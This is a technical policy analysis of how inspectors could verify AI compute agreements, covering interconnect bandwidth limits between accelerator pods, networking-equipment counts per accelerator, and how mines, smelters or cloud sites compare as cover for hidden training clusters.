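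Such a strict limit is also inconvenient for honest owners. Under it, loading the 405-billion-parameter model into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would also have to ensure that the pod had no other outside connection. Even 500 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone connection, might be enough to include a pod in a distributed training run, so they suggest that each pod might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Because the limit relies on replaceable equipment, a government that abandoned the agreement could restore the fast links fairly quickly.

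### A test on four accelerators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a working monitor and measured how much traffic training and inference generate. Aaron Scher supervised the project, so it isn't a fully independent test of his proposal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, connected by a single 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link. A program on each server recorded the traffic every 15 seconds, and they mostly worked with five-minute averages.

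The training test consisted of fine-tuning two language models, one with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion. Both runs averaged 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, although one chart's caption gives about 1 GB/s. Inference with a 70-billion-parameter model averaged about 10 kB/s, with brief spikes as requests came in. Even at 1 GB/s, average traffic during training was about 100,000 times higher than during inference.

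The tests also covered images and video, which might have broken the pattern because they are much larger than text. Image generation peaked at about 700 kB/s with one request every two seconds. Video needed less bandwidth because each clip took so long to compute that the servers had little to send.

Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s between servers. One of their ordinary training runs moved more than 10 terabytes. Moving that much data takes under an hour and a half at 2 GB/s but would take almost four months at 1 MB/s. A low-communication training run still set off their alarm, because its occasional exchanges reached 150 to 200 MB/s.

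However, the limit leaves little room for image traffic. The peak of 700 kB/s came from a cluster with four old accelerators handling 30 requests a minute. If traffic grew in proportion to requests, 45 a minute would exceed the limit. A commercial image service on newer hardware would need a higher limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that inspectors should adapt the limit to each owner's work, but this would let owners bargain over each adjustment.

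### The DeepSeek-R1 estimate

Four accelerators can't show what happens with a frontier model, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients come to

671 billion × 2 = 1.342 terabytes per step.

Each group of accelerators with its own copy of the model must send this much data and receive the same amount. If a step takes 10 seconds, the total is about 268 GB/s, which the paper rounds down to 100 GB/s.

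For inference, they assume that each accelerator handles 10,000 tokens per second, around the top of what SemiAnalysis has measured. A rack of 72 accelerators, with two bytes per token, then needs

72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes per second, or 1.44 MB/s.

With inference traffic rounded up to 1 MB/s, training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic as inference. Without the rounding, the ratio is about 190,000. The step time is a guess, but a training step would have to take weeks for training traffic to fall to the level of inference traffic.

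The rack's inference traffic is already above the proposed limit of 1 MB/s, even for text. This doesn't contradict the experiment, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their thresholds are specific to their models and cluster. But it does mean that the limit can't be the same for every site, so it has to be set according to how many accelerators are behind it and how fast they are.

The estimate also suggests that the margin between training and inference traffic can shrink. Counting one direction only, DeepSeek-R1's training needs about 93,000 times as much traffic as its inference, compared with 1.5 million times in Scher and Thiergart's example. Training traffic is almost the same in both, about 130 GB/s, so the difference comes from inference, for which Scher and Thiergart assumed only about 300 tokens per second per accelerator. Faster inference sends more text through the same link, so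 inspectors would have to keep raising the limit, which would leave more bandwidth for someone trying to train.

### Weaknesses of the test

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their hardware bore little resemblance to a real data center's. Links between accelerators inside each server were about 20 times slower than in a well-equipped server of the same generation. Commercial inference often spreads one model over dozens of accelerators in several servers, so a limit between individual servers could block legitimate work. Inspectors would have to apply the limit between larger groups of servers instead. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also didn't test the many small experiments that developers run, which may look different from both a full training run and a public service.

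A more serious weakness is that the owner runs the monitoring software on their own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable". It also covers only the main network card and the connections inside each server, while a complete monitor would have to cover every network card and the operators' maintenance networks. Security hardware that signs the measurements could provide stronger assurance, or a separate device could enforce the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a 2026 prototype by Amodo that uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors.

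Changes in how developers train models could also undermine the limit. The measurements apply to training that updates all of a model's weights and exchanges gradients at every step. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, so inference makes up much of the work and weight updates a smaller part. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning or LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights and so sends much less data. Scher and Thiergart raised a similar concern in 2024. If developers spent most of their computing power on generating data for models to learn from, a limit on gradient traffic would not affect most of that work.

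However, the mechanism is cheap and easy to explain. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a simple monitor would take an engineer a few weeks. Inspectors need only the volume of traffic, so the owner can encrypt its contents. Developers already have a related reason to limit traffic, because a thief who wants to copy a model has to move its weights out of the data center. Anthropic limits outgoing data for this reason, though at the edge of the data center rather than between groups of accelerators inside it.

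The results are encouraging for ordinary training and text inference, where a factor of 100,000 leaves room for large errors in the estimates. They are much less informative about a government that controls the monitored machines and can choose its training method.

### Which sites a limit would cover

An agreement has to define which groups of accelerators it covers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s. Accelerators count as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, are networked to work on a task together, or have links between their servers that total more than 25 gigabits per second. Three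 ordinary eight-accelerator H100 servers in one building would qualify, as would a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack.

The institute chose these numbers so that ordinary people wouldn't break the rules by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside data centers. The memory limit makes it harder to train one model across many clusters that are each too small to count under the rules.

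Governments would have 120 days to move all covered clusters into declared sites and submit a register of them. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs of more than 10²². The institute estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, assuming they run at full speed throughout. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² and five years to reach 10²⁴.

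A pod of 128 H100s, the size in Scher and Thiergart's example, could reach the higher figure in about seven and a half months at 40% of peak speed, without sending any gradients out of the pod. Keeping external links slow therefore isn't enough to enforce the draft's ban. The pods would have to be smaller, or inspectors would need some other way to check what happens inside them.

The limits in these proposals differ enormously, partly because they have different purposes. The table converts them all to bytes.

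| Limit | Applies to | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| US export rule, 2022 | All links of one chip, both directions | 600 GB/s |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Combined links between servers | 3.1 GB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, 2026 | Links between servers with two accelerators each | 1 MB/s |
| Scher and Thiergart's example, 2024 | Links out of a pod of 128 accelerators, each direction | 0.125 MB/s |

The draft treaty uses its figure to decide which accelerators count together. The figure would not prevent training, since a network at 25 gigabits per second could have carried nearly all the traffic from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's ordinary training runs. Parshall notes that it permits normal commercial use of servers but would hardly constrain anyone trying to evade the agreement, except with the smallest clusters.

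Parshall points out that even for that purpose, nobody can enforce it at the time of sale. Two companies could buy the same servers and network cards, and one could connect them at 10 gigabits per second and the other at 100. The other two tests, whether accelerators are in the same place and whether they work together, also depend on what the buyer does after the sale.

### Sites that nobody has declared

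Parshall separates two questions for inspectors. Completeness is whether they have accounted for every accelerator that could train a model, and correctness is whether owners are using the declared accelerators as they said they would. A limit on interconnect addresses correctness, because someone has to know where the site is to install the equipment, read the monitor and check for other connections. Scher and Thiergart likewise propose interconnect limits only for accelerators that inspectors have already located.

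The owner of a hidden cluster would not install the limiter. Every declared site could pass every check while the hidden cluster trained at full speed without affecting any of the measurements. Effective limits at declared sites might make hidden clusters more attractive, because they would make it harder for a government to break the agreement at a site that inspectors visit.

Limits at known sites could still help the search indirectly. The draft treaty's register would list the accelerators in each covered cluster and their "associated interconnects", with updates at least every 90 days. If that included switches and transceivers, inspectors would know how much of this equipment declared sites contain, which is one of the two totals in a supply balance. Owners who had agreed to limit the speed of links between pods would also have little reason to keep buying fast switches for those links.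 An order for thousands of such switches would then be harder to explain than it is today, though this would help only if inspectors could see the order.

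## How much networking equipment a cluster needs

Inspectors can use a supply balance to estimate the number of hidden accelerators from a surplus of parts only if they know k, the number of parts each accelerator needs. For optical transceivers, they can work out k from the network's layout and check it against manufacturers' parts lists. The calculation is simple, but owners use several network designs, and k varies more than thirtyfold among them.

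### Counting the links

Take 1,024 H100s joined by a non-blocking network with two layers of switches. Each accelerator has one link to a leaf switch, which makes 1,024 links. The leaf switches must be able to pass on everything the accelerators send, so another 1,024 links of the same speed run from the leaf switches up to the spine switches. A third layer would add 1,024 more. A network with L layers therefore has L links per accelerator. If every link is optical, it needs a transceiver at both ends, so

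transceiver ends per accelerator = 2L.

For the 1,024 H100s, this gives 4,096 ends at 400 gigabits per second. The cluster can use fewer physical modules than that, because one module often serves two 400-gigabit ports. Sellers label these double-port modules 800G, and 2,048 of them would be enough.

Nvidia's own parts list, *Major Components*, comes very close to this. For a standard cluster of 127 servers with 1,016 H100s, it lists 1,536 double-port modules for the switches and 508 for the servers, a total of 2,044, or 2.01 per accelerator. It also lists 2,040 cables, one for each accelerator plus 1,024 between the two layers of switches.

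ATOP, a transceiver seller, reached a different total for almost the same cluster. Its *How Many Optical Transceivers Does an NVIDIA H100 Cluster Really Need?* (2024) counts 1,536 double-port modules and 1,024 single-port ones for 1,024 H100s. That is still 4,096 ends, but 2,560 modules, because ATOP assumes single-port modules at the servers. Some servers have eight single-port sockets, but Patel and Nishball describe a network board that some buyers, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, use to replace these with four double-port ones. One cluster could therefore appear in the records as 2,048, 2,560 or 4,096 transceivers, depending on the server and on whether a clerk counts modules or ends.

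The number of switches follows from the same reasoning. Of the 2L ends that belong to each accelerator, one is at the server and the other 2L − 1 are at switches. With N accelerators and p ports per switch,

switches = N(2L − 1)/p.

Nvidia's QM9700 switch has 64 ports at 400 gigabits per second, so connecting 1,024 accelerators with two layers of switches takes 3,072/64 = 48 switches, the same number as on the parts list. For 16,384 accelerators and three layers, the formula gives 1,280 switches. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* also lists 1,280, made up of 512 leaf, 512 spine and 256 core switches.

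These counts cover only the network that carries training traffic. The 127-server cluster also has a separate storage network, with another 16 switches of the same model and 627 modules. An analyst who counted all the modules as training equipment would overestimate the cluster's size by about 30%.

### A cluster of 100,000

The number of switch layers depends on the size of the cluster and the number of ports on each switch. Switches below the top layer use half their ports for links down and half for links up, while those in the top layer use all their ports for links down. The largest non-blocking network with L layers of p-port switches therefore connects 2(p/2)ᴸ accelerators.

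| Ports per switch | Most accelerators in two layers | Most accelerators in three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 144 | 10,368 | 746,496 |
| 512 | 131,072 | 33.6 million |

Three layers of the 128-port Ethernet switches on sale in 2024 can connect 100,000 accelerators. This network needs about 3,900 switches, 300,000 cables and 600,000 transceiver ends, which 300,000 double-port modules can provide. If the cables averaged 30 metres, their total length would be 9,000 kilometres. Using 64-port InfiniBand switches would require a fourth layer, raising the totals to 400,000 modules and about 10,900 switches.

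The layer count also helps settle the dispute over whether small sites need much less equipment per accelerator than big ones. A site with 5,000 accelerators needs two layers of 128-port switches and 10,000 double-port modules. Twenty such sites would need 200,000 modules, a third fewer than a single site with 100,000 accelerators. A cluster divided into sites of that size still needs most of the equipment, so the supporters of network records are mostly right on this point, at least for networks with plug-in optics. The requirement falls sharply only at much smaller sites. Up to 128 accelerators can share one switch, and if the racks are close enough together, copper cables might be enough for all the links.

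Owners also buy more modules over time than a cluster holds at once, because they replace some that fail. Patel and Nishball assume that a link lasts five years on average, which implies that a fifth of the links fail each year. If every failure used up a module, a cluster with 300,000 links would need 60,000 replacements a year. The true number is probably well below that, since some failed links recover without new parts, but an old cluster will still have a longer purchase record than a new one of the same size.

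### Cost and power

Networking is the biggest expense in a cluster after the servers. In *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) put it at 15% of the total cost for Nvidia GB300 racks connected by three layers of InfiniBand switches, and at 18% with four. In the three-layer network, transceivers at Nvidia's prices account for 60% of the networking cost, or 9% of the cluster's total cost.

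Other suppliers charge less. Patel and colleagues assume that a generic 1.6T module, which serves two of the 800-gigabit links that GB300 accelerators use, costs $1,000. At that price, the modules for 100,000 GB300s would cost about $300 million. That is much less than the accelerators would cost, but it is a large order for any transceiver seller.

Inspectors can learn less from the network's power use. For 200,000 GB300s on a three-layer network, Patel and colleagues estimate that the computing equipment would draw 435 megawatts, including 17 megawatts for the transceivers, or 85 watts per accelerator. The whole network accounts for about 9% of the power, so its share would be hard to distinguish from outside the building.

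### Thin upper layers and copper cables

Very large clusters usually need less equipment than the formula predicts because their owners give the top layer less capacity. Patel and Nishball describe a design with four pods of 24,576 H100s. Each pod has a non-blocking three-layer network, and a fourth layer with a seventh of the capacity joins the pods. Each accelerator then accounts for 3 1/7 links instead of four. The cluster needs about 309,000 double-port modules, compared with about 393,000 if the fourth layer had full capacity.

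Copper can replace the optics at the bottom of the network. In Nvidia's recommended layout, each server connects to eight different leaf switches, some of them many racks away, so those links have to be optical. Some owners instead put the leaf switch in the middle of the rack, within reach of copper. For the same four pods, Patel and Nishball calculate that this removes 98,304 transceivers at the servers, and the leaf switches no longer need modules for those links either. Between a quarter and a third of the network's links become copper, consistent with the formula when one layer of optics out of four or three is removed. A three-layer network would then need two double-port modules per accelerator instead of three.

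An analyst with only transceiver records couldn't tell this three-layer network from an all-optical one with two layers. Switch records would help, because the three-layer network needs five switch ports per accelerator and the two-layer one needs only three.

Nvidia's NVL72 racks contain far more copper, but this doesn't change the number of transceivers a cluster needs. Each rack holds 5,184 copper cables, 72 for each accelerator, all in the scale-up network. When Nvidia announced the design, some investors expected demand for transceivers to fall. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) explains that they were wrong because the rack still has 72 ports for the scale-out network, one per accelerator, the same ratio as in H100 servers.

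Replacing the copper in an NVL72's scale-up network with optics would take 1,296 modules per rack. Each of the 72 accelerators can send 7.2 terabits per second to the others, which would require nine 800G modules at its own end of the links and nine at the switches. At the 16 to 17 watts per module that Patel and colleagues give, the modules would draw about 21 kilowatts, close to the 20 kilowatts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the copper design had saved. But copper reaches only about two metres at these speeds, which limits a copper scale-up network to one or two racks. Nvidia intends to stay with copper into 2027 and 2028 by packing 144 accelerators into a single rack.

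### Optical circuit switches

Google's TPU pods also need fewer transceivers, because they use optical circuit switches. These switches redirect light from one fibre to another, often with tiny movable mirrors, so they need no transceivers of their own. Because they can't read the addresses on packets, their paths have to be set in advance.

Shou and colleagues describe how Google arranges TPUs in cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips and joins the cubes through optical switches. Each of a cube's six faces has 16 chips, and one optical link leaves the cube from each chip on each face, which makes 96 links for 64 chips. Each link has a transceiver at the cube and none at the switch, so a TPU needs an average of 1.5 transceiver ends, compared with six for an accelerator on a three-layer switched network.

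The figure of 1.5 is a minimum for a large cluster because it leaves out the frontend network that joins the pods. According to Patel and Nishball, Google has to build a larger frontend than most owners of GPU clusters. The frontend uses ordinary switches, so it needs some of the transceivers that the pods do without. Any cloud company might buy the same equipment.

Shou and colleagues go further and propose putting the optical switching inside the transceiver. Their design joins accelerators in rings and has no separate switches in the scale-up network. They estimate that it would cost 31% as much as the equivalent part of an NVL72. Inspectors looking for switches would find none for that network, though they would find an unusual type of transceiver.

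### Fewer layers

Switches with more ports can make a layer unnecessary. Nvidia's SN6800 Ethernet switch has 512 ports at 800 gigabits per second, enough to join 131,072 accelerators in two layers. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then need 400,000 transceiver ends instead of 600,000. Owners can get a similar effect from smaller switches by splitting each port into two that run at half the speed. This doubles the number of ports, so by the formula for network size, a two-layer network can join four times as many accelerators.

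To keep the total speed up, the owner connects each accelerator to several parallel networks, called planes, which each carry part of the traffic. *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* (杨, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei described a two-layer network with four planes for up to 512,000 of its accelerators. A conventional two-layer network of that size would need switches with about 1,000 ports each, so either Huawei splits the ports very finely or the networks inside its pods do some of the switching.

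Planes also complicate the count, because buyers can choose how many to install. A design for GB300 racks from the network equipment maker Cisco connects 72 ports per rack at 400 gigabits per second with one plane and 144 with two. The two-plane cluster has twice as many scale-out links for the same number of accelerators.

### Huawei's optical pods

All these variations reduce the number of modules or change it by a factor of about two, but Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 raises it several times over. The system joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators in a single scale-up network across 16 racks. Copper cables can't span that distance, so Huawei used optical links. The Ascend 910C is less powerful than Nvidia's newest chips, and Huawei compensates by connecting more of them closely.

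Huawei's own description, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), gives the number of links but not of modules. The accelerators sit in 48 servers. Each server has seven switch chips, and each of those has 16 links to a second layer of switches in separate racks:

48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links.

The second layer has 7 × 16 chips with 48 ports each, which also makes 5,376 ports, so every port is used and the network is non-blocking.

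The module count is an outside estimate. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimates that the system needs 6,912 modules of 400G, or 18 per accelerator, but its subtitle gives 14 per chip. Both numbers can be right if 14 of the 18 belong to the scale-up network. That makes 5,376 modules for the 5,376 links, so each module would serve two slower links. The other four per accelerator match the formula's result for a two-layer scale-out network with single-port modules. The estimate is therefore consistent with Huawei's figures, though Huawei hasn't confirmed it.

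An analyst who applied Nvidia's ratio to Huawei's modules would greatly overestimate the number of accelerators. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C pods, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all of them are full CloudMatrix systems, 1,000 pods contain 384,000 accelerators and 6.9 million modules. The same number of modules would serve 1.7 million accelerators in two-layer H100 clusters with single-port modules. The analyst would overestimate computing power by even more, because by Patel and colleagues' figures an Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of the computing power of an H100.

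Knowing the type of module makes this mistake less likely. CloudMatrix uses linear modules, which leave out the signal-processing chip found in most transceivers. A record would point to Huawei's design if it included the module's model rather than only a description like "optical transceiver, 400G".

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, uses both copper and optical links. Links inside each cabinet of 64 accelerators are electrical, while fibres and optical circuit switches connect the cabinets, according to 陶 (2026) in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. Huawei hasn't published a module count for this system either. Huawei's *Product Features* lists a link speed of 1.68 terabytes per second for each accelerator, counting both directions, or 6.7 terabits per second each way. If every accelerator could use its full speed between cabinets, each would need the equivalent of about eight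 800G modules at its own end. A cheaper design with less capacity between cabinets would need fewer.

### Optics that no longer plug in

Counting plug-in modules may stop being useful altogether if co-packaged optics replaces them. A transceiver plugs into the front of a switch, 15 to 30 centimetres from the switch chip. The electrical signal weakens over that distance, so the transceiver needs a processor to clean it up before turning it into light. Co-packaged optics puts the parts that make and receive light, called optical engines, right beside the switch chip. The signal hardly has to travel, so the processor is unnecessary. Patel and colleagues estimate that an optical engine and its laser use 4 to 5 watts for every 800 gigabits per second, compared with 16 to 17 for a plug-in module. Meta measured a similar saving on a Broadcom switch, from 15 watts to 5.4.

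Co-packaged optics matter to inspectors because they replace the plug-in transceivers at switches. In a three-layer network, five of the six transceiver ends for each accelerator are at switches, and if every switch used co-packaged optics, none of those five would appear in transceiver sales. The server's end of the fibre would still need a plug-in module, unless the network card also had built-in optics. With plug-in modules only at the servers, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 50,000 double-port modules instead of 300,000.

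This technology reached customers in 2026. By June, Nvidia had begun delivering InfiniBand switches with co-packaged optics to companies including the cloud provider Lambda, according to TechNews' *每機櫃可省 3kW 功耗！Lambda 開箱輝達首款 CPO 交換器* (2026). According to the market analysts TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*, Nvidia was also shipping an Ethernet version to selected partners, and Broadcom was making limited shipments of its own switch. Nvidia then announced full production of the Ethernet version.

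On 16 November, Lambda announced a cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia accelerators in Quebec that uses co-packaged switches with 144 ports each. Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, reports that the companies call it the first large-scale deployment running production AI work. Two layers of 144-port switches can connect 10,368 accelerators, enough to fill 144 racks. If Lambda's cluster is that size and non-blocking, it uses 216 switches, which replace about 15,600 double-port modules.

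Ten thousand accelerators are a tiny part of the world's stock, and cloud companies have reasons to delay switching to co-packaged optics. Patel and colleagues calculate that the switch saves at most 7% of a cluster's cost and 4% of its power. It also makes the network switches harder to repair and leaves the owner less able to make transceiver suppliers compete. In January, Patel and colleagues expected slow adoption in scale-out networks and much greater use in scale-up networks by the end of the decade. Most clusters that inspectors would look for in late 2026 would therefore still have plug-in modules, but a new cluster might use co-packaged optics instead.

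Huawei has moved faster with a related technique, near-packaged optics, in which the optical engine sits close to the switch chip but remains a separate component. newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026) carries the company's announcement of the Atlas 960E, a pod of up to 4,096 accelerators with 5,500 optical engines. Huawei says the engines replace 48,000 800G plug-in modules, or about 12 per accelerator. The figures are consistent, because each engine carries 7.2 terabits per second, as much as nine modules, so 5,500 engines have slightly more total capacity than 48,000 modules.

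Huawei makes the optical engines itself and installs them in its own pods, so there may be no separate sale for inspectors to find. That could change if many firms sold interchangeable engines, because purchase records could then include them as they now include transceivers. LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Unveils the Industry’s First NPO Optical Engine with Built-in Light Source* (2026) reproduces a company statement that more than 40 vendors support a proposed standard for such modules.

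Co-packaged switches are more distinctive, and a cluster needs fewer of them. The 512-port SN6800, for example, is liquid-cooled and contains four switch chips. About 590 of them in two layers could connect 100,000 accelerators, or roughly 170 accelerators per switch. Inspectors would have far fewer items to trace, but losing track of even a few dozen would hide a sizeable cluster.

The lasers also remain. Nvidia places them in separate units that feed light to all the optical engines in a switch. 张 reports in *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！* that this design needs 75% fewer lasers than plug-in modules do, and names Lumentum and TFC as the suppliers of laser components. If those suppliers shared their figures, inspectors could use the number of laser units to check the number of switches.

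### From modules to accelerators

Suppose inspectors find 300,000 modules that no declared site accounts for. The table shows how many accelerators these modules could connect in each design. Ranges depend on whether the servers use double-port or single-port modules. The other modules in switched networks are double-port, and those in CloudMatrix are 400G.

| Network | Modules per accelerator | Accelerators for 300,000 modules |
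|---|---|---|
| Co-packaged switches, plug-in modules at servers only | 0.5–1 | 300,000–600,000 |
| Google TPU pod, single-port modules, frontend excluded | 1.5 | 200,000 |
| Two layers | 2–2.5 | 120,000–150,000 |
| Three layers, copper between servers and leaf switches | 2 | 150,000 |
| Three layers | 3–3.5 | 86,000–100,000 |
| Four layers, top layer with a seventh of the capacity | 3.1–3.6 | 82,000–95,000 |
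| Four layers | 4–4.5 | 67,000–75,000 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 18 | 17,000 |

The full range is 17,000 to 600,000, a factor of about 36. Inspectors would usually know enough to narrow it. If the modules' model numbers ruled out Huawei's pods, and other evidence pointed to Nvidia servers with two to four layers of ordinary switches, the range would shrink to 67,000 to 150,000. Records of the switches could narrow it further by showing the number of layers.

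Even with the wide range for k, a supply balance is still useful because inspectors can count the modules at declared sites directly. Uncertainty about k affects only the estimate of how many accelerators a surplus could connect, and 300,000 unexplained modules would justify a search whether they connected 17,000 accelerators or 150,000. The absence of a surplus is harder to interpret because an Atlas 960E needs no plug-in modules for its scale-up network, so thousands of accelerators could be missing from the declared sites without any transceivers being unaccounted for.

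## Whether the equipment distinguishes training from its cover

A surplus of modules suggests that a hidden cluster exists but doesn't show where it is. To narrow the search, inspectors can compare what an owner has bought for a site with what the owner claims to do there. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Bitcoin mines, data centers and continuous-process factories all draw steady power. Their networks differ greatly, though, except when the claimed activity is itself cloud computing.

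### Bitcoin mining

A mining machine repeats one small calculation. It takes a block header, a short summary of a proposed batch of bitcoin transactions, and runs it through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random. If the number falls below a target, the block is valid and the miner earns a reward. Otherwise the machine changes a few bits of the header and tries again. Bitmain's Antminer S21 XP, a current model, makes 270 trillion attempts per second.

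No mining attempt helps with the next one, so the machines don't need to communicate with each other. Each needs to communicate only with a mining pool, a group of miners who combine their work and divide the rewards. According to Bitcoin Optech, which documents bitcoin technology, the pool can use less than 200 bytes to send a template for the block header and the transaction that pays the reward. The machine fills in the template and returns "shares", results that miss the real target but fall below an easier one. Shares prove how much work the machine has done.

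A newer protocol, Stratum V2, has even smaller messages. In its published code, docs.rs' *mining_sv2 9.0.0*, a basic job contains a few identifying numbers and a 32-byte summary of the transactions, which total less than 50 bytes before encryption. A share is six 32-bit numbers, or 24 bytes. According to Stratum V2's *SV2 in Detail*, one job gives the machine about 280 trillion headers to try for each value of the timestamp. An S21 XP tries them all in just over a second, and by then the timestamp has advanced, so it can start on another 280 trillion.

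Bitmain's *Network Bandwidth and Load* calculates the internet speed a mine needs, in megabits per second, by dividing the number of machines by 150. Each S21 XP mining machine draws 3,645 watts, so 100 megawatts would run about 27,400 of them, ignoring cooling. By Bitmain's rule, they would need 183 megabits per second in total, which is less than many homes have.

The mining machines' own ports are also slow. An S21 XP has a single Ethernet port that runs at 10 or 100 megabits per second. The water-cooled S23 Hyd makes more than twice as many attempts per second but has the same port, according to Bitmain's *Antminer S23 Hyd. Product Manual* (2025). The usual link for one H100 is 4,000 times faster. The gap is even wider per unit of power. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 of its Rubin accelerators, whose scale-out links could send a total of 72,000 terabits per second.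 The ports in a 100-megawatt mine could send a total of 2.7 terabits per second.

A genuine mine with 27,400 machines would need about 570 switches with 48 ports each, so a record listing only "600 network switches" is consistent with mining. Those switches would be cheap models with copper cables, though, and the mine would need only a few slow optical modules to connect buildings too far apart for copper. It's hard to think of a mining purpose for even one 400-gigabit port, which could carry the pool traffic of more than 2,000 mines of this size.

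Some cryptocurrency miners use GPUs instead of specialised machines. Ethereum miners did so until 2022, when that currency stopped relying on mining, and miners of some smaller currencies still do. Claiming to mine could help an owner explain a delivery of GPUs, but it wouldn't explain a fast network between them, because each GPU works alone on jobs from a mining pool.

Cryptocurrency mines are worth checking because a small share of their power could supply a large AI cluster. The 137 American mines that Koopmanschap and Barten cite have a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and 1% of that would run about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

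### Smelters and electrolysis plants

An aluminium smelter passes a huge current through long rows of cells, called pots, where the metal separates from dissolved alumina. Each pot needs a computer to monitor its voltage, feed in alumina and adjust the gap between the electrodes. AP Technology's *Anode Technology* (2019) describes a system in which one controller handles up to two pots. An Ethernet loop on the shop floor links the controllers to servers that keep backups and compile reports.

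At the EMAL smelter in Abu Dhabi, each production area needed its own network so that a problem in one area wouldn't spread to another. The owner then joined these networks over Ethernet to share data with its planning and business software, according to Cisco's *Aluminium Smelter Benefits from New Approach to Networking* (2011). Rockwell Automation describes how Aluminium Bahrain replaced three older kinds of control network with a single Ethernet network that ran over fibre already in the plant. Both suppliers were advertising their own equipment, so they had no reason to understate a smelter's networking needs.

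A rough calculation shows how little data is involved. PROFINET is a common form of Ethernet for factories. A device that exchanges 60-byte packets over it every millisecond takes up 0.86% of a 100-megabit link, according to SEW-Eurodrive's *Network load*. Suppose that a large smelter has 1,000 pots and 500 controllers, and that every controller communicates this often. Together they would produce

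500 × 0.86 = 430 megabits per second.

A single 800-gigabit port could carry about 1,900 times as much. The real figure is probably lower than 430 megabits per second, because a pot's temperature and chemistry change slowly and its controller has little need to report every millisecond.

Plants that make hydrogen or chlorine by electrolysis control different equipment, mostly rectifiers, pumps, valves and gas sensors, but these also send short messages at modest speeds. Security cameras and an office server room would add traffic. A handful of 100-gigabit switches in that server room wouldn't be suspicious.

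Hundreds of 800-gigabit switches at a plant would need explaining. A reference design from the chipmaker AMD uses about 61 switches, each with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second (64 ports at 800 gigabits), for a 4-megawatt cluster of about 2,000 accelerators. At that ratio, 300 switches would serve about 10,000 accelerators. The plant's owner might have an honest explanation, such as letting part of the site to a data center company that wants its grid connection. But the owner would then be admitting that the site has a data center, and inspectors could ask whether anyone had declared it.

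### Commercial cloud

The contrast does not hold for a cloud company, because serving a large model can also require a fast network. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described its system for serving its V3 and R1 models. The system spread each copy of the model over 144 Nvidia H800 accelerators in 18 servers to generate text, and used groups of 32 accelerators in four servers to read users' prompts.

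DeepSeek did this because its models are mixtures of experts, with 256 experts in most layers. In a large group, each accelerator has to store only a few experts, and each expert receives enough tokens at a time to keep the hardware busy. Huawei's paper on serving models with CloudMatrix 384 describes a similar arrangement with 160 accelerators, each containing two processor dies that hold one expert each.

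All this spreading out generates traffic. DeepSeek's models represent a token as 7,168 numbers. In each of 58 layers, the accelerator handling the token sends those numbers to eight experts, at one byte per number, and the experts' answers come back at two bytes per number. For each token that makes

7,168 × 8 × 58 × (1 + 2) ≈ 10 million bytes.

DeepSeek reported that a server with eight accelerators generated 14,800 tokens per second on average, or 1,850 per accelerator. At about 10 megabytes per token, each accelerator sends about 18.5 gigabytes, or 148 gigabits, per second. Nearly all of this traffic leaves the server, because most of a token's experts are on the other 17 servers, and it uses more than a third of the capacity of a 400-gigabit link. An honest inference company therefore has a good reason to buy the same network cards, leaf switches and transceivers as a company that trains.

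In newer systems, much of this exchange can stay inside the rack. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia's scale-up switches speed up this kind of all-to-all traffic. But the buyer still gets fast scale-out links. Nvidia advertises the GB300 NVL72, which has 800-gigabit scale-out links, as "purpose-built" for inference with reasoning models, and sells its successor, the Vera Rubin rack, for both training and inference. Fast network cards are therefore almost no evidence of whether the owner is doing training or inference.

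Sarbakysh and Moskvin explain that training and inference both involve heavy communication within groups of dozens or low hundreds of accelerators, but that only training also has to combine gradients across copies of the model. The two may therefore differ in how much network lies above these groups.

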